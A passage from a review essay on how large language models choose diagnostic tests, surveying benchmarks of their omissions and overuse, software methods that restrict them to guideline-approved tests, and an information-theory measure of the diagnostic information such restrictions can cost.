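*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) was an early large study. It used the records of 2,400 real patients who had come to an emergency department with abdominal pain and turned out to have appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis or an inflamed gallbladder. Three models based on Meta's Llama 2 received each patient's history and had to request physical examination findings, laboratory tests and scans. No list limited what they could request.

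The guidelines for all four diseases call for a physical examination, preferably before anything else. The three models requested one for 98%, 88% and only 64% of patients. For laboratory tests, Hager and colleagues grouped the guidelines' requirements into categories, such as signs of inflammation, and gave a model credit for each category from which it ordered at least one test. The patients' own doctors had covered every category, but none of the models did so consistently. Open Assistant, the best of the three, checked for inflammation in 93% of patients with appendicitis, but it requested pancreatic enzymes, the central blood test for pancreatitis, in only 56.5% of patients with that disease. It diagnosed 44% of the pancreatitis patients correctly.

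The models often reached a diagnosis without asking for a scan of the abdomen, and Hager and colleagues called them hasty. Once every two to five patients, the models also requested a tool that did not exist. An approved list would have stopped those requests, but it would not have made the models order the enzyme tests they left out.

The Llama 2 models, from 2023, often could not tell whether a laboratory value was above or below the normal range printed next to it, so their error rates are weak evidence of how current models perform. But failing to order tests was also the larger fault in the GPT-4o study.

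Zayed and colleagues wrote 15 cases with GPT-4o's help, ten from general practice and five from emergency care. For each case, a panel of three clinicians and a laboratory specialist agreed on which tests were essential and which were useful but less important. GPT-4o then recommended tests ten times per case with each of two prompts. Its precision was 68% and its recall was 51% with a direct instruction. Precision rose to 82% but recall fell to 41% when the prompt told it to reason step by step and avoid unnecessary tests. The more cautious prompt acted rather like a soft restriction, giving fewer unwanted tests but more missing ones.

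One case is a 60-year-old man whose fatigue, pallor and dark stools suggest internal bleeding and iron loss. The experts considered ferritin essential. GPT-4o recommended it once in ten attempts with the direct prompt and never with the step-by-step prompt, although it usually ordered other measures of iron. It recommended a test for hidden blood in the stool in all 20 attempts, although that test was on none of the experts' initial lists. An approved list might or might not include the stool test. It would include ferritin for iron deficiency, but listing ferritin would not have prompted GPT-4o to order it.

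The study's design explains part of the low recall. Eleven of the tests that GPT-4o often missed belong to the comprehensive metabolic panel, a standard group of blood tests that American doctors order as one item. The Leuven menu has no such item, so the model had to name each test separately. As Zayed and colleagues point out, these tests are so routine that a real clinic would be unlikely to leave them out. The study also used only 15 cases, all of them invented.

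### Knowing a guideline and following it

A model might omit a test because it has not learned that the guideline recommends it. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, tried to measure knowledge of guidelines separately from their use. They collected 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and August 2025 from nine countries and regions and two international organisations, and extracted 32,155 recommendations. For each recommendation, a language model wrote a conversation in which a clinician applies it.

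In the detection task, the tested model read the full conversation and had to identify the recommendation. In the adherence task, the conversation stopped just before the clinician gave the advice. The tested model wrote the next reply without a list or guideline text to guide it, and a judge model checked whether the reply agreed with the guideline. The eight models detected 71% to 90% of the recommendations but adhered to 22% to 63%. GPT-5 had the highest adherence, but it could name the guideline behind a recommendation only 30% of the time, and the other models did much worse. This matters for a clinician who wants to check the source.

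The gap between detection and adherence was wider for the 6,632 recommendations that could prevent severe harm within hours or days. GPT-5 detected 87% of these and adhered to 61%, compared with 79% and 63% of all recommendations. All eight models showed the same fall in adherence.

Detection can overstate knowledge, because recognising advice in a conversation is easier than producing it. Some of the gap must come from this difference. The recommendations also cover treatment and prevention, not just tests. However, 56 clinicians helped check the benchmark, and they judged that nearly all the shortened conversations ended at a reasonable point to give the recommended advice.

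Chen and colleagues used a soft restriction: they put the full text of the relevant guideline in the prompt, so no model had to remember it. To build their benchmark, MEGA-CDP, they used GPT-5.2 to turn each of 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines into a decision tree and write a patient case for each route through the tree, 42,353 cases in all. They tested 16 models on 7,458 of these cases.

When the models received the whole case at once, GPT-5.4 followed the pathways most closely, with a consistency cost of 28%, but only 63% of its final decisions were correct. Qwen3-235B had the highest share of correct decisions, 76%, with a consistency cost of 41%. Following the pathway and reaching the right answer therefore did not always go together, as with the invented patient whose D-dimer was 580.

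In a second version of the task, the model had to ask for the patient's information one question at a time, which is closer to how clinicians order tests. The average cost rose by 27 percentage points, and the share of correct decisions fell by about 41 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with a cost of 56% and correct decisions in 45% of cases. GPT-5.4 fell to 24% correct, partly because it completed only three quarters of the conversations in the required format. Chen and colleagues show one case in which Claude reached the right decision but left out steps, added unnecessary ones, jumped ahead and reversed the order.

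The cases are synthetic, and their single reference pathway may penalise a reasonable alternative. Still, when two people compared pairs of pathways by eye, their choices agreed with the consistency cost 90% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. A model can evidently have the right guideline in its prompt and still not follow it. (Methods that raise compliance are the subject of *How is the restriction enforced in software?*)

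### Too many tests or too few?

The case for restriction is strongest if models order too many tests. The main evidence that they do comes from Zhu and colleagues, who ran nine models through their simulated hospital, using patients based on detailed cases in medical journals. The models could order any test, and the software supplied the results. On average, GPT-5's orders had a 3.1% overlap with the tests in the original case, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's had 5.3%. The much smaller Qwen3-30B had the highest overlap, at 27%. GPT-5 also used only 7% of the results it had ordered, whereas Llama 3.3 used 93%. Zhu and colleagues concluded that all nine models tended to order too many tests, especially GPT-5 and Gemini.

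Low overlap alone cannot support that conclusion, since overlap also falls when a model misses tests. If GPT-5 had ordered every test in the original cases, an overlap of 3.1% would mean it had ordered about 32 tests for each one the real doctors used. That seems implausible, so GPT-5 probably also missed many of the original tests, or the scoring failed to match tests with different names. The low use of results is better evidence of waste. But GPT-5 had the highest diagnostic score of the nine, with the correct disease among its first five suggestions in 47% of cases, so the extra tests did not obviously mislead it.

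*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports a similar pattern. It compared models with physicians on three decisions: whether to recommend self-care, a clinic visit, or tests and referrals. Most of the models escalated care unnecessarily more often than the physicians did, although behaviour varied considerably between models.

In the Boston benchmark, by contrast, the doctors ordered more than the models. Four emergency physicians from Hangzhou, China, worked through some of the same cases, and their tests typically cost $613 per patient at American Medicare prices, compared with $105 to $479 for the nine models in the comparison. This suggests that language models don't always order excessively, but it doesn't establish how they compare with doctors in general, because the physicians were reading machine translations and Chinese doctors often order extra tests to protect themselves. Qwen3.8-27B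 was the most accurate model and had the lowest typical testing cost, $105, yet it missed 30% of the diagnoses that needed urgent treatment. Across all ten models, the share missed ranged from 24% to 45%.

In 45% of the failed cases, the same model also failed when it received the complete record, with every test result the hospital had. In those cases it had misread the evidence rather than failed to order a test, so a longer or shorter list of tests would not have helped.

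Omissions also accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark, which consists of 100 cases that primary care doctors had sent to specialists and 1,000 variants of them. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Across 20 language models and four clinical search tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Recall was lower than precision for nearly every model. The researchers also scored an imaginary system that recommends nothing, which is in effect a model with an empty approved list. It could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the real models.

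NOHARM's design somewhat favours this result. The actions include treatment, counselling and follow-up, and many of the omissions were of advice that a doctor might take for granted. The specialists rated only medical harm to the patient, so a wasteful but harmless blood test hardly counts against a model. *IatroBench* (2026), which is not specific to test ordering either, found more harm from omission than from wrong advice in all six models it examined.

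Human doctors also omit needed tests and order unnecessary ones. Zayed and colleagues cite an analysis of 15 years of research on laboratory testing, which put underuse at 45% and overuse at 21%. Both errors can easily occur in the same set of orders. With the direct prompt, GPT-4o omitted about half of the tests the experts wanted, and about a third of its recommendations were unwanted.

A restriction could add to the omissions if the software based the approved list on the conditions the model suspects. If the model left pulmonary embolism off its differential diagnosis, the tests for embolism would be missing from the list too. According to TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, gave 21 models 29 published cases in stages. The models named the right disease more than 90% of the time once they had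 all the information, but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time.

The GPT-4o study allows a rough estimate of the benefit. In the first round of the panels' work, each expert listed tests independently. Across both prompts, 56% of GPT-4o's unwanted recommendations were for tests that no expert had listed in that round. Suppose an approved list contained every test from those first lists and the tests the panels finally agreed on, and GPT-4o did not replace blocked recommendations. If the 56% also holds for the direct prompt alone, the list would remove about 18 of the 32 unwanted tests in every 100 recommendations. Precision would rise from 68% to about 83%, and recall would stay at 51%.

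## How is the restriction enforced in software?

That estimate assumed software that blocks every unlisted test and allows every listed one. Real software must first identify the test, the suspected condition and the facts that approval depends on, and it can get any of these wrong. Researchers have built most of the necessary parts separately, usually for other purposes. Together, the parts would work roughly as follows.

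### From the guideline to an order

A developer starts by turning the guideline into a table that a program can read. Each row holds a condition, a test and a precondition, meaning whatever must be true of the patient before the approval applies. Three of the rows for pulmonary embolism might be:

| Suspected condition | Test | Precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | D-dimer | Probability below 50%, and no D-dimer result from this visit |
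| Pulmonary embolism | CT pulmonary angiography | Probability of 50% or more, or a D-dimer at or above this patient's threshold |
| Pulmonary embolism | Ventilation/perfusion scan | As for CT, and the patient cannot have the CT scan |

The program then repeats a short loop for each patient:

```
repeat:
    facts     = what the model extracts from the record
    suspected = diseases to which the model gives at least 5%
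    permitted = tests in rows where the condition is suspected,
                the precondition is true for these facts,
                and the hospital offers the test
    options   = permitted + "no further test" + "ask a clinician"
    choice    = the option the model picks
    if choice is not in options, or its precondition no longer holds:
        choice = "ask a clinician"
    if choice is "no further test" or "ask a clinician":
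        stop
    order the test and add its result to the record
```

The permitted tests are the set $P(D, K)$ defined earlier, where a diagnosis counts as suspected if its probability is at least 5%, an arbitrary cut-off. The patient of Bao and colleagues whose probability of embolism started at 5% would only just have met it.

A mistake in one row of the table affects every patient that row covers. A programmer who wrote "below 50%" in one row and "above 50%" in the next would leave a patient at exactly 50% with neither test. Language models can now do much of the drafting. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help write guideline rules as code. They then checked the code's structure, ran it on examples based on the guidelines and reviewed it by hand. They froze the rules before their experiments, but a hospital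 would have to update them as guidelines change.

The table may also have no row for the patient. In *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment*, Yao, Chae and colleagues (2025) tried to match 2,513 short patient descriptions to the American College of Radiology's criteria. They had to drop 719 (29%) because the criteria gave no guidance on the main complaint, such as a skin disease. For these patients, a program would block every test if it treated a missing row as a refusal, and none if it treated it as permission. The loop above passes them to a clinician, which is safer but could mean many referrals.

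Next, the model has to extract the facts. Lu and colleagues tested this in lung cancer, where the stage depends on the size of the tumour and how far it has spread. In their system, MedDEx, a language model picks the evidence out of the record and fixed rules calculate the stage. With three small models, MedDEx got the exact stage right in only 18% to 32% of cases. The same models did much worse when they worked out the stage themselves (0.1% to 3.4%), and larger models would presumably do better. But correct rules still give a wrong stage if the model supplies the wrong tumour size. In suspected embolism, a model that missed an operation from three weeks earlier would lower the Wells score by 1.5 points and might put the patient in the wrong row.

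Some facts will be missing from the record altogether. If it doesn't mention an allergy to contrast dye, the program can allow the CT scan and risk a reaction, or block the scan for a great many patients. A better table would mark the facts that a clinician must enter before the test becomes available.

The program also has to recognise different names for the same test. A guideline might use "CT pulmonary angiography", a doctor "CTPA" and the hospital's order menu "CT chest, PE protocol". Software that stored only the first name would reject the other two. In *One Score, Two Speeds*, Singh, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied real order menus at Oracle Health, which makes health-record software. For each of 214 requests, a search retrieved 20 candidate orders for drugs, tests or procedures, and a model ranked them. In 54% of the lists, some candidates had almost the same name, and 21%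 contained variants of a scan's method or protocol. In nine cases the search missed the order that the clinician eventually signed, so the researchers replaced the last candidate with it, because the model could not otherwise have ranked it first.

Approximate matching handles misspellings but can merge things that are different. *MedKGI* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) looks first for an identical disease name, then for one within three single-letter changes, then for one with a similar meaning. Hypothyroidism and hyperthyroidism, an underactive and an overactive thyroid, are only two changes apart, so the software could confuse them if one was missing from its database. If a developer applied the same rule to tests, "CT head" would match "MRI head". Standard codes avoid most of these problems, but somebody has to link each row of the table to the hospital's own codes and check the links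 whenever the menu changes.

Once the permitted set is ready, the software can hold the model to it in several ways. It can let the model write freely and reject any answer outside the set. It can block each next word that would lead outside the set, a technique known as constrained decoding. Or it can label the options A, B, C and so on, and read off the probability that the model gives to each letter. If $\ell_k$ is the logarithm of the probability for option $k$, the software rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

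$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

Bao and colleagues used this method when they ran their agent with an ordinary language model. Rescaling produces a top choice even if none of the options is good. Suppose a model gives three permitted tests probabilities of 3%, 1% and 1%, and gives the other 95% to words outside the menu. After rescaling, the first test has 60% and looks like a fairly confident choice. The options in the loop therefore include "no further test" and "ask a clinician".

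A final check catches choices that are invalid or out of date. Singh and colleagues accepted a ranking only if the program could read it and it covered every candidate; otherwise they used a simpler ranking they already had. Five of 96 rankings failed this check. Bao and colleagues' agent, Decision2Care, checks the drugs it selects against the patient's allergies and kidney function. For one patient with appendicitis and an allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor, it first chose a combination with ceftriaxone and then one with cefazolin, both related to cefaclor. The software flagged both combinations, and the third passed. A similar check could stop a CT scan with contrast if the patient's kidney function had worsened since the model last read the record.

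The program has to interpret the result correctly before it starts the loop again. The usual D-dimer threshold of 500 μg/L is in fibrinogen-equivalent units, but some laboratories report in D-dimer units. A result of 300 μg/L in D-dimer units corresponds to about 600 μg/L in fibrinogen-equivalent units. A program that ignored the difference would treat 300 as normal and remove the CT scan from the permitted set.

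Repeat tests need their own rule. A ban on repeats would have stopped models in the Boston benchmark from ordering the same CT scan repeatedly, but it would also have blocked the second troponin sample that can reveal a heart attack. The table has to state whether the model may order each test again and, if so, after how long.

### Hard restrictions

Yao and colleagues built something close to this loop for scans, first described in the preprint *Evidence Is All You Need* (2024). A language model reads a one-sentence description of the patient and picks the best match from the College of Radiology's 224 topics. Ordinary code then looks up the scan, if any, that the criteria recommend for that topic. The model never names a scan itself, so it cannot order one that the criteria leave out.

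In the preprint, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice of scan was at least 40% more accurate in every set of cases with the lookup than when it recommended a scan directly. The journal version gives the improvement as up to 62.6%. But "accurate" meant that the scan agreed with the criteria, and the model was not given the criteria when it recommended scans directly. The experiment shows that looking up the College's answer works better than relying on the model's memory of it. It did not measure whether patients got the right diagnosis.

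The model can pick the wrong topic and still choose the right scan. For example, if a patient has had a major blunt injury and the model picks the topic for penetrating torso injuries, it still arrives at the same set of X-rays. Asking Claude to reason step by step improved its choice of topic by up to 17%, but made no significant difference to its choice of scan.

The reference topic also sometimes seems wrong. In one example from the preprint, the annotators assigned a 49-year-old smoker with four months of breathlessness and a dry cough to lung cancer screening. Screening is for people without symptoms, so a topic on chronic cough or breathlessness would arguably suit him better, and it might lead to a different scan. Where several topics fitted a patient, the annotators chose the most acute and life-threatening one. This rule is sensible for labelling, but it reduces the differential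 diagnosis to one condition. The lookup also uses only the topic, so it would need another step to separate patients with a raised D-dimer from those with a normal one.

Decision2Care also imposes a hard restriction, but it uses a closed catalogue and has no approved list for any condition. In each round, the controller applies the fixed rules described earlier to a short menu of actions: examining the patient, reviewing vital signs, ordering laboratory tests or a scan, reviewing the patient's usual medicines, or making the final diagnosis. For laboratory tests, the model ranks groups of tests, and the controller then orders the tests in a group that pass the 0.5 threshold, up to 12 panels or 40 individual items at a time. For scans, the model picks one combination of method and body region or chooses to stop imaging. The controller ends the work-up after 30 actions if the model has not already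 done so.

These menus prevent the model from inventing tests, as Bao and colleagues point out, but it can still choose a pointless one. If the model gave a head CT the highest probability for a patient with suspected appendicitis, the controller would order it.

Decision2Care already has most of what an approved list would need. After each action, the software can prompt the model for the probability of each of 12 diseases. It records these probabilities but does not use them to decide which tests to offer. A developer could change it to offer only tests approved for at least one disease whose probability is above a cut-off. Until someone does this and compares the results, Decision2Care's 86.5% diagnostic accuracy is not evidence for approved lists.

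Software can also restrict the kind of action a model takes. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 2,428 general-practice cases, in which the permitted actions depend on the stage of the visit. At first the model may question the patient, request an examination or test, refer the patient to a specialist, or give a diagnosis. A referral ends the visit. After a diagnosis, the model may only treat the patient. The model therefore cannot treat a patient before diagnosing them, though it can still diagnose too early.

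The researchers call this rule a control for the benchmark and do not claim it shows that models can follow a workflow on their own. Sixteen models still made serious mistakes under it. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy but failed to refer 67% of the patients who needed a referral, although the rule allowed referral at any point before the diagnosis. Huatuo-o1, a medical model, had the lowest rate of missed referrals, at 39%, but it also failed to manage 60% of the patients a GP could have treated.

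GPAgentBench-2K handles individual tests differently, by listing in the prompt the examinations and tests for which the case has results. A request for anything else returns a notice that the result is unavailable. The list makes the task easier than real practice because it shows which tests the patient's doctors ordered. The models' diagnostic accuracy was up to 21 percentage points higher when the benchmark offered two kinds of action instead of six. However, those runs supplied the evidence from the omitted actions at the start, so the improvement is not evidence that restricting tests helps.

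A rule engine applies the guideline in place of the model. In MedDEx, the model fills in the facts that the guideline requires, code follows the guideline's branches, and the model writes up the outcome. If the guideline allows several options, the model chooses among them. Lu and colleagues compared MedDEx with six methods in which a language model applied the same guideline itself. On MEGA-CDP, the benchmark built from guideline decision trees, MedDEx with the small model Qwen3-8B agreed with the guideline's conclusion in 96.3% of cases, compared with 83.7% for the best of the six methods.

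More deliberation by the model was not a good substitute for rules. A single model given the guideline reached 83.2%, better than four of the five more elaborate methods, some of which had several models discuss the case. On MedGUIDE, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about cancer guidelines, MedDEx led by less than half a point because the guideline often left more than one option open. However, MedDEx needed only two model calls per case, compared with almost 21 for one of the group-discussion methods.

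The 96.3% probably overstates how well the rule engine would work in practice. Each MEGA-CDP case follows one route through a decision tree, so it should contain the facts on which the tree branches. Real records are messier, and the lung cancer results show how much can go wrong before the rules are applied. Lu and colleagues also focused mainly on treatment, so their results are only indirect evidence about choosing tests.

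### Soft restrictions

In Singapore, Tung, Le and colleagues (2025) built a tool that advises on PSA, a blood test used to look for prostate cancer. Their study, *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models*, combined a fixed rule in the software with an instruction to the language model, and each caused one failure. The software first estimated the patient's life expectancy from his age and other illnesses. It blocked screening for men over 72 and for those unlikely to live another ten years. For everyone else, it retrieved passages from the European and American urology guidelines and instructed the model to base its advice on them.

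Over five runs on 44 invented cases, 95.5% of the tool's recommendations agreed with at least one of the two guidelines. Five junior doctors reached 62% from memory and 74% when they could look things up. The hard rule wrongly denied screening to a 72-year-old man with strong risk factors. The soft restriction failed to prevent an unnecessary repeat test for a 55-year-old with a PSA of 2.8 ng/mL. A retrieved passage gave 3.0 as the usual threshold and advised repeating a moderately raised result, and the model treated 2.8 as moderately raised.

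Both errors occurred in all five runs. A programmer could correct the first by adding an exception for high-risk men, and could be certain that the exception would apply. The second is harder to fix because the model already had the right threshold and misapplied it.

The simplest soft restriction is an instruction in the prompt, but GPT-4o still recommended tests outside the Leuven menu after being given the menu. Optional access to guidelines may also have little effect. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, DxEvolve, that can consult guidelines and research papers while it investigates a patient. Removing both sources reduced its average diagnostic accuracy by only 0.9%, though the guidelines might have had more effect on which tests the agent ordered than on its final diagnosis.

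Knowledge graphs guide the model more closely. A knowledge graph stores facts as links, such as those between a disease and its symptoms. In MedKGI, the language model proposes a differential diagnosis, and the software finds those diseases in the graph, considers only the symptoms linked to them, and favours questions with the highest expected information gain. Wang and colleagues report that this made the dialogues 30% more efficient on average.

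MedKGI narrows down questions about symptoms. A graph that linked diseases to tests could narrow a menu of tests in the same way, but it would need better probabilities. MedKGI gives every symptom of a disease the same probability, one divided by the number of symptoms linked to that disease. If a disease has ten linked symptoms, each gets a probability of 10%, whether it is typical or rare, and adding an eleventh lowers the probability of the other ten.

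GraphDx does include tests. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GraphDx*, had language models build a graph that links each disease to its findings, and each finding to the tests that can confirm it. The software scores a test $\tau$ by

$$U(\tau) = \frac{\sum_f V(f)\,\eta(f,\tau)}{1 + c_\tau\,\iota_\tau},$$

where $V(f)$ is how useful finding $f$ would be for telling the leading diseases apart, $\eta(f,\tau)$ is how well the test detects it, $c_\tau$ is the test's cost level and $\iota_\tau$ reflects how invasive it is. Suppose a blood test and a scan both have a numerator of 6 and an invasiveness of 1. If the blood test's cost level is 1 and the scan's is 3, the blood test scores 3 and the scan 1.5.

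GraphDx passes the highest-scoring tests to a language model as part of a summary, and the model writes the order. This is a soft restriction because, as Tan and colleagues describe it, the model could still name a different test, although they say the summary constrains it to medically valid paths. On exam-style cases with the model DeepSeek-V3, GraphDx raised the share of successful diagnoses from 68% to 89% and cut the average cost of tests from $1,062 to $537. Some of that improvement may come from a simultaneous change in how the graph scores diseases. Language models supplied the links between findings and tests, so no medical body has approved those links.

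Developers can also train a model to follow guidelines, so that it needs no list or guideline text when it sees a patient. Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, do this with a method called GUIDER. The model writes out a path of decisions and an answer, and its reward in training is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}}\,(1 + \lambda R_{\text{path}}).$$

$R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $R_{\text{path}}$ measures how closely the path resembles several plausible guideline paths, and $\lambda$ sets the path's weight. Using several paths avoids penalising a model for a reasonable alternative route. But a model that follows the guideline perfectly and reaches a wrong answer receives no reward. If the invented 62-year-old with a D-dimer of 580 did have a clot, the model that went straight to CT would be rewarded, but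 the one that complied with the pathway would not.

The measure of resemblance is also rough. It compares the words in two paths but ignores their order, so a path with the scan before the D-dimer can score as well as the correct sequence. It also discards words of one or two letters, which would include "CT". Even so, Qwen3-14B trained with GUIDER scored 82.5 for accuracy and 73.5 for guideline adherence on MedGUIDE, each about three points above the best comparable training method. Adherence is still incomplete, so training alone cannot serve as a hard restriction.

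Penalties in training have similar limits. Chen and colleagues trained a small model on GPAgentBench-2K with penalties for missed referrals, unnecessary referrals and expensive tests. The share of needed referrals that the model missed fell from 90% to 82%, but unnecessary referrals rose from 21% to 26%.

### Editing the text as the model writes it

A language model writes its answer a piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it, so changing the earlier text can change what follows. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia (2026), in *Answer Engineering*, use software that checks the model's reasoning against rules for the medical protocol while the model is still writing. When a passage breaks a rule, the software replaces the passage or inserts the required words, and the model continues from the corrected text. The model needs no retraining.

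For example, a model might write that a normal D-dimer makes a scan unnecessary for a patient with a high probability of pulmonary embolism. A rule could replace that sentence with a statement that the D-dimer cannot rule out a clot in a high-risk patient. The model would then be more likely to recommend the scan.

Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia tested the method on sudden sensorineural hearing loss, a rapid loss of hearing caused by damage to the inner ear or its nerve. They generated pairs of cases from templates, so that the model had to distinguish a target condition from a contrasting one. Without guidance, the model complied with the protocol in 54.5% of the target cases and 1.6% of the contrasting cases. When they asked it to reason step by step, compliance fell to 25.1% in the target cases and rose to 58.9% in the contrasting cases.

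Step-by-step reasoning raised the average of the two figures from 28% to 42%, so it did not simply make the model worse. The unguided model seems to have favoured one answer almost regardless of the case, and reasoning seems to have reduced this bias without making the model follow the protocol. The higher average would not reassure a hospital much, though, if the target condition was the one that needed urgent care.

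With the edits, compliance reached 83.5% for the target condition and 77.9% for the contrasting one. Both are large improvements, which suggests that many of the failures came from skipped or garbled steps that a rule could repair. Compliance is still far from guaranteed, because the model writes freely after each edit. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia say the method protects only partly against omitted steps. The rules also have to recognise an error however the model phrases it, which is easier with cases from templates than with real patients. The benchmark concerned telling two conditions apart, so nobody yet knows how well the edits would control the choice of tests.

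### Guarantees, upkeep and failures

A hospital could combine several of these methods, for example by using a rule engine to build the permitted set of tests and a knowledge graph to rank them. The guarantees in the table hold only if the code works as intended.

| Method | What it guarantees | Upkeep | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or retrieved guideline | Nothing | Replace the text when the guideline changes | The model ignores or misreads the text |
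| Knowledge graph (MedKGI, GraphDx) | Nothing about the test the model finally names | Correct the links and merge synonyms | A link is wrong or missing, or the model departs from the ranking |
| Training reward (GUIDER) | Nothing for an individual patient | Retrain the model when the guideline changes | The model follows an old guideline or takes steps in the wrong order |
| Answer Engineering | A correction wherever the text matches a rule | Write rules for each protocol and its likely phrasings | The model words an error unexpectedly, or errs after the correction |
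| Closed catalogue (Decision2Care) | Every test is one the hospital offers | Keep up with the hospital's menu | The model orders a real but pointless test |
| Actions by stage of visit (GPAgentBench-2K) | No treatment before a diagnosis | Revise the stages if the workflow changes | The model picks the wrong action from those permitted |
| Topic lookup for scans | The scan matches the criteria for the chosen topic | Update the topics and their scans | The topic is wrong, or none fits the patient |
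| Rule engine with preconditions (MedDEx) | The same facts always lead to the same permitted options | Rewrite and retest the rules for each new guideline | The model extracts a wrong fact, or a rule contains a mistake |

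## How much information can the restriction cost?

A hard restriction can work as its developer intended and still block the test that would have given the doctor the most information about the patient. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, provides a way to measure that loss.

### Entropy and expected information gain

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient has one particular disease and puts the probability at $p$. The standard measure of the doctor's uncertainty is entropy:

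$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5, as for a coin toss, 0.88 bits when $p$ is 0.30, and 0 when the doctor is certain. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, explains entropy as average surprise, or how surprised the doctor should expect to be on learning the truth.

The expected information gain of a test $t$ is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy after it. If $P(r)$ is the probability of result $r$, and $p_r$ is the probability of disease after that result, then

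$$G(t) = H(p) - \sum_r P(r)\,H(p_r).$$

The cost of restriction is the best gain among all the tests a hospital could do, $T$, minus the best gain among the permitted tests, $P$:

$$C = \max_{t \in T} G(t) - \max_{t \in P} G(t).$$

With exact probabilities, $C$ is never negative, because every permitted test is also in $T$. It is zero whenever the most informative test is approved, however many other tests the list leaves out. Even a long list can lose a great deal of information if it omits that test.

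### A worked example

In an invented example, a patient has a 0.30 probability of having a disease. Test A, which is approved for the disease, has a sensitivity of 0.80 (it is positive in 80% of people with the disease) and a specificity of 0.70 (it is negative in 70% of people without it). Test B, which is not approved for it, has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90.

Of 100 such patients, 30 have the disease. Test A is positive in 24 of them and in 21 of the 70 healthy patients. The probability of disease is 53% after a positive result and 11% after a negative one. The entropies are 0.997 and 0.497 bits, and their weighted average is 0.722, so the gain is 0.881 − 0.722 = 0.159 bits. The definition averages over both results because a positive result leaves the doctor less certain than before.

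Test B moves the probability to 80% or 2.3%, depending on the result. The average entropy falls to 0.357 bits, a gain of 0.524 bits of information. The restriction loses 0.365 bits, about 70% of what test B would have provided.

We can convert this into diagnostic accuracy by assuming the doctor always picks the more probable answer. With no test, the doctor says nobody has the disease and is right about 70 patients in 100. With test A, the doctor is right about 24 sick patients and 49 healthy ones.

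| Tests done | Expected information gain | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 70% |
| A | 0.16 bits | 73% |
| Two independent tests like A | 0.29 bits | 83% |
| B | 0.52 bits | 91.5% |

Further approved tests can recover part of the loss. A second test recovers over half of the lost accuracy but only about a third of the lost information, provided it is independent, meaning that its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Repeating the same test would not count. A third test adds less than one percentage point of accuracy, and the doctor would need six to do better than test B alone. Each test takes time and money, and some carry risks.

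Real tests often provide some of the same information. Benish analyses data on 1,057 patients with a suspected clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg. On average, a clinical score provided 0.111 bits and a D-dimer test provided 0.125 bits. Together they provided 0.197 bits, less than the sum of the separate amounts, and more than two thirds of the original uncertainty remained.

Pathways can also lose information by reducing a measurement to "positive" or "negative". For the exercise ECG, a heart tracing taken during exertion, Benish shows that a single cut-off discards about a third of the information for most starting probabilities. Software that permits the right test but stores only whether the result passed a threshold causes a similar loss, which $C$ does not include.

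A restriction can help even a model whose probabilities are exact, if the model chooses tests one at a time and always picks the most informative next test. In a hypothetical example from Benish, one test provides 0.281 bits alone and another 0.083, but together they provide 0.424, more than the sum. Suppose a hospital approves these two tests but not a third, which provides 0.30 bits alone and leaves the others with at most 0.05 to add. If limited to two tests, an unrestricted model would start with the third and end with at most 0.35 bits, whereas the restricted model would get 0.424. An unrestricted model that planned both tests together would avoid this loss.

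### How ACTMED estimates the gain

A doctor rarely knows how well every test performs in patients like the one they are seeing, so ACTMED uses results simulated by a language model. The model generates ten results for each candidate test, using a prompt designed to produce variety, including outliers. The software averages the resulting shifts in the probability of disease, adjusts for cost if the developer has set costs, and picks the test with the highest score.

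The method fails if the simulated results are poor. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues found that the small medical model BioMistral-7B generated fractional numbers of previous pregnancies. LLaMA-70B often gave the same value in all ten draws, so the software could not estimate how widely the real result might vary.

ACTMED measures each shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a shift from $p$ to $q$, this is

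$$D(q\,\|\,p) = q\log_2\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The KL divergence for a single result can be very different from the change in entropy. A positive result on test A raises entropy by 0.12 bits but has a KL divergence of 0.17 bits. A negative result lowers entropy by 0.38 bits and has a KL divergence of 0.15 bits. When the results are weighted by how often they occur, the average reduction in entropy and the average KL divergence are both 0.159 bits.

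They agree because the probabilities after the test average to the prior, the probability before it: 0.45 × 0.533 + 0.55 × 0.109 = 0.30. In general, if the imagined probabilities average $\bar q$, then

$$\text{average KL} - \text{entropy reduction} = (\bar q - p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p},$$

which is zero when $\bar q = p$. Coherent estimates always satisfy that condition, since a model that expects a test to raise the probability should have raised it already.

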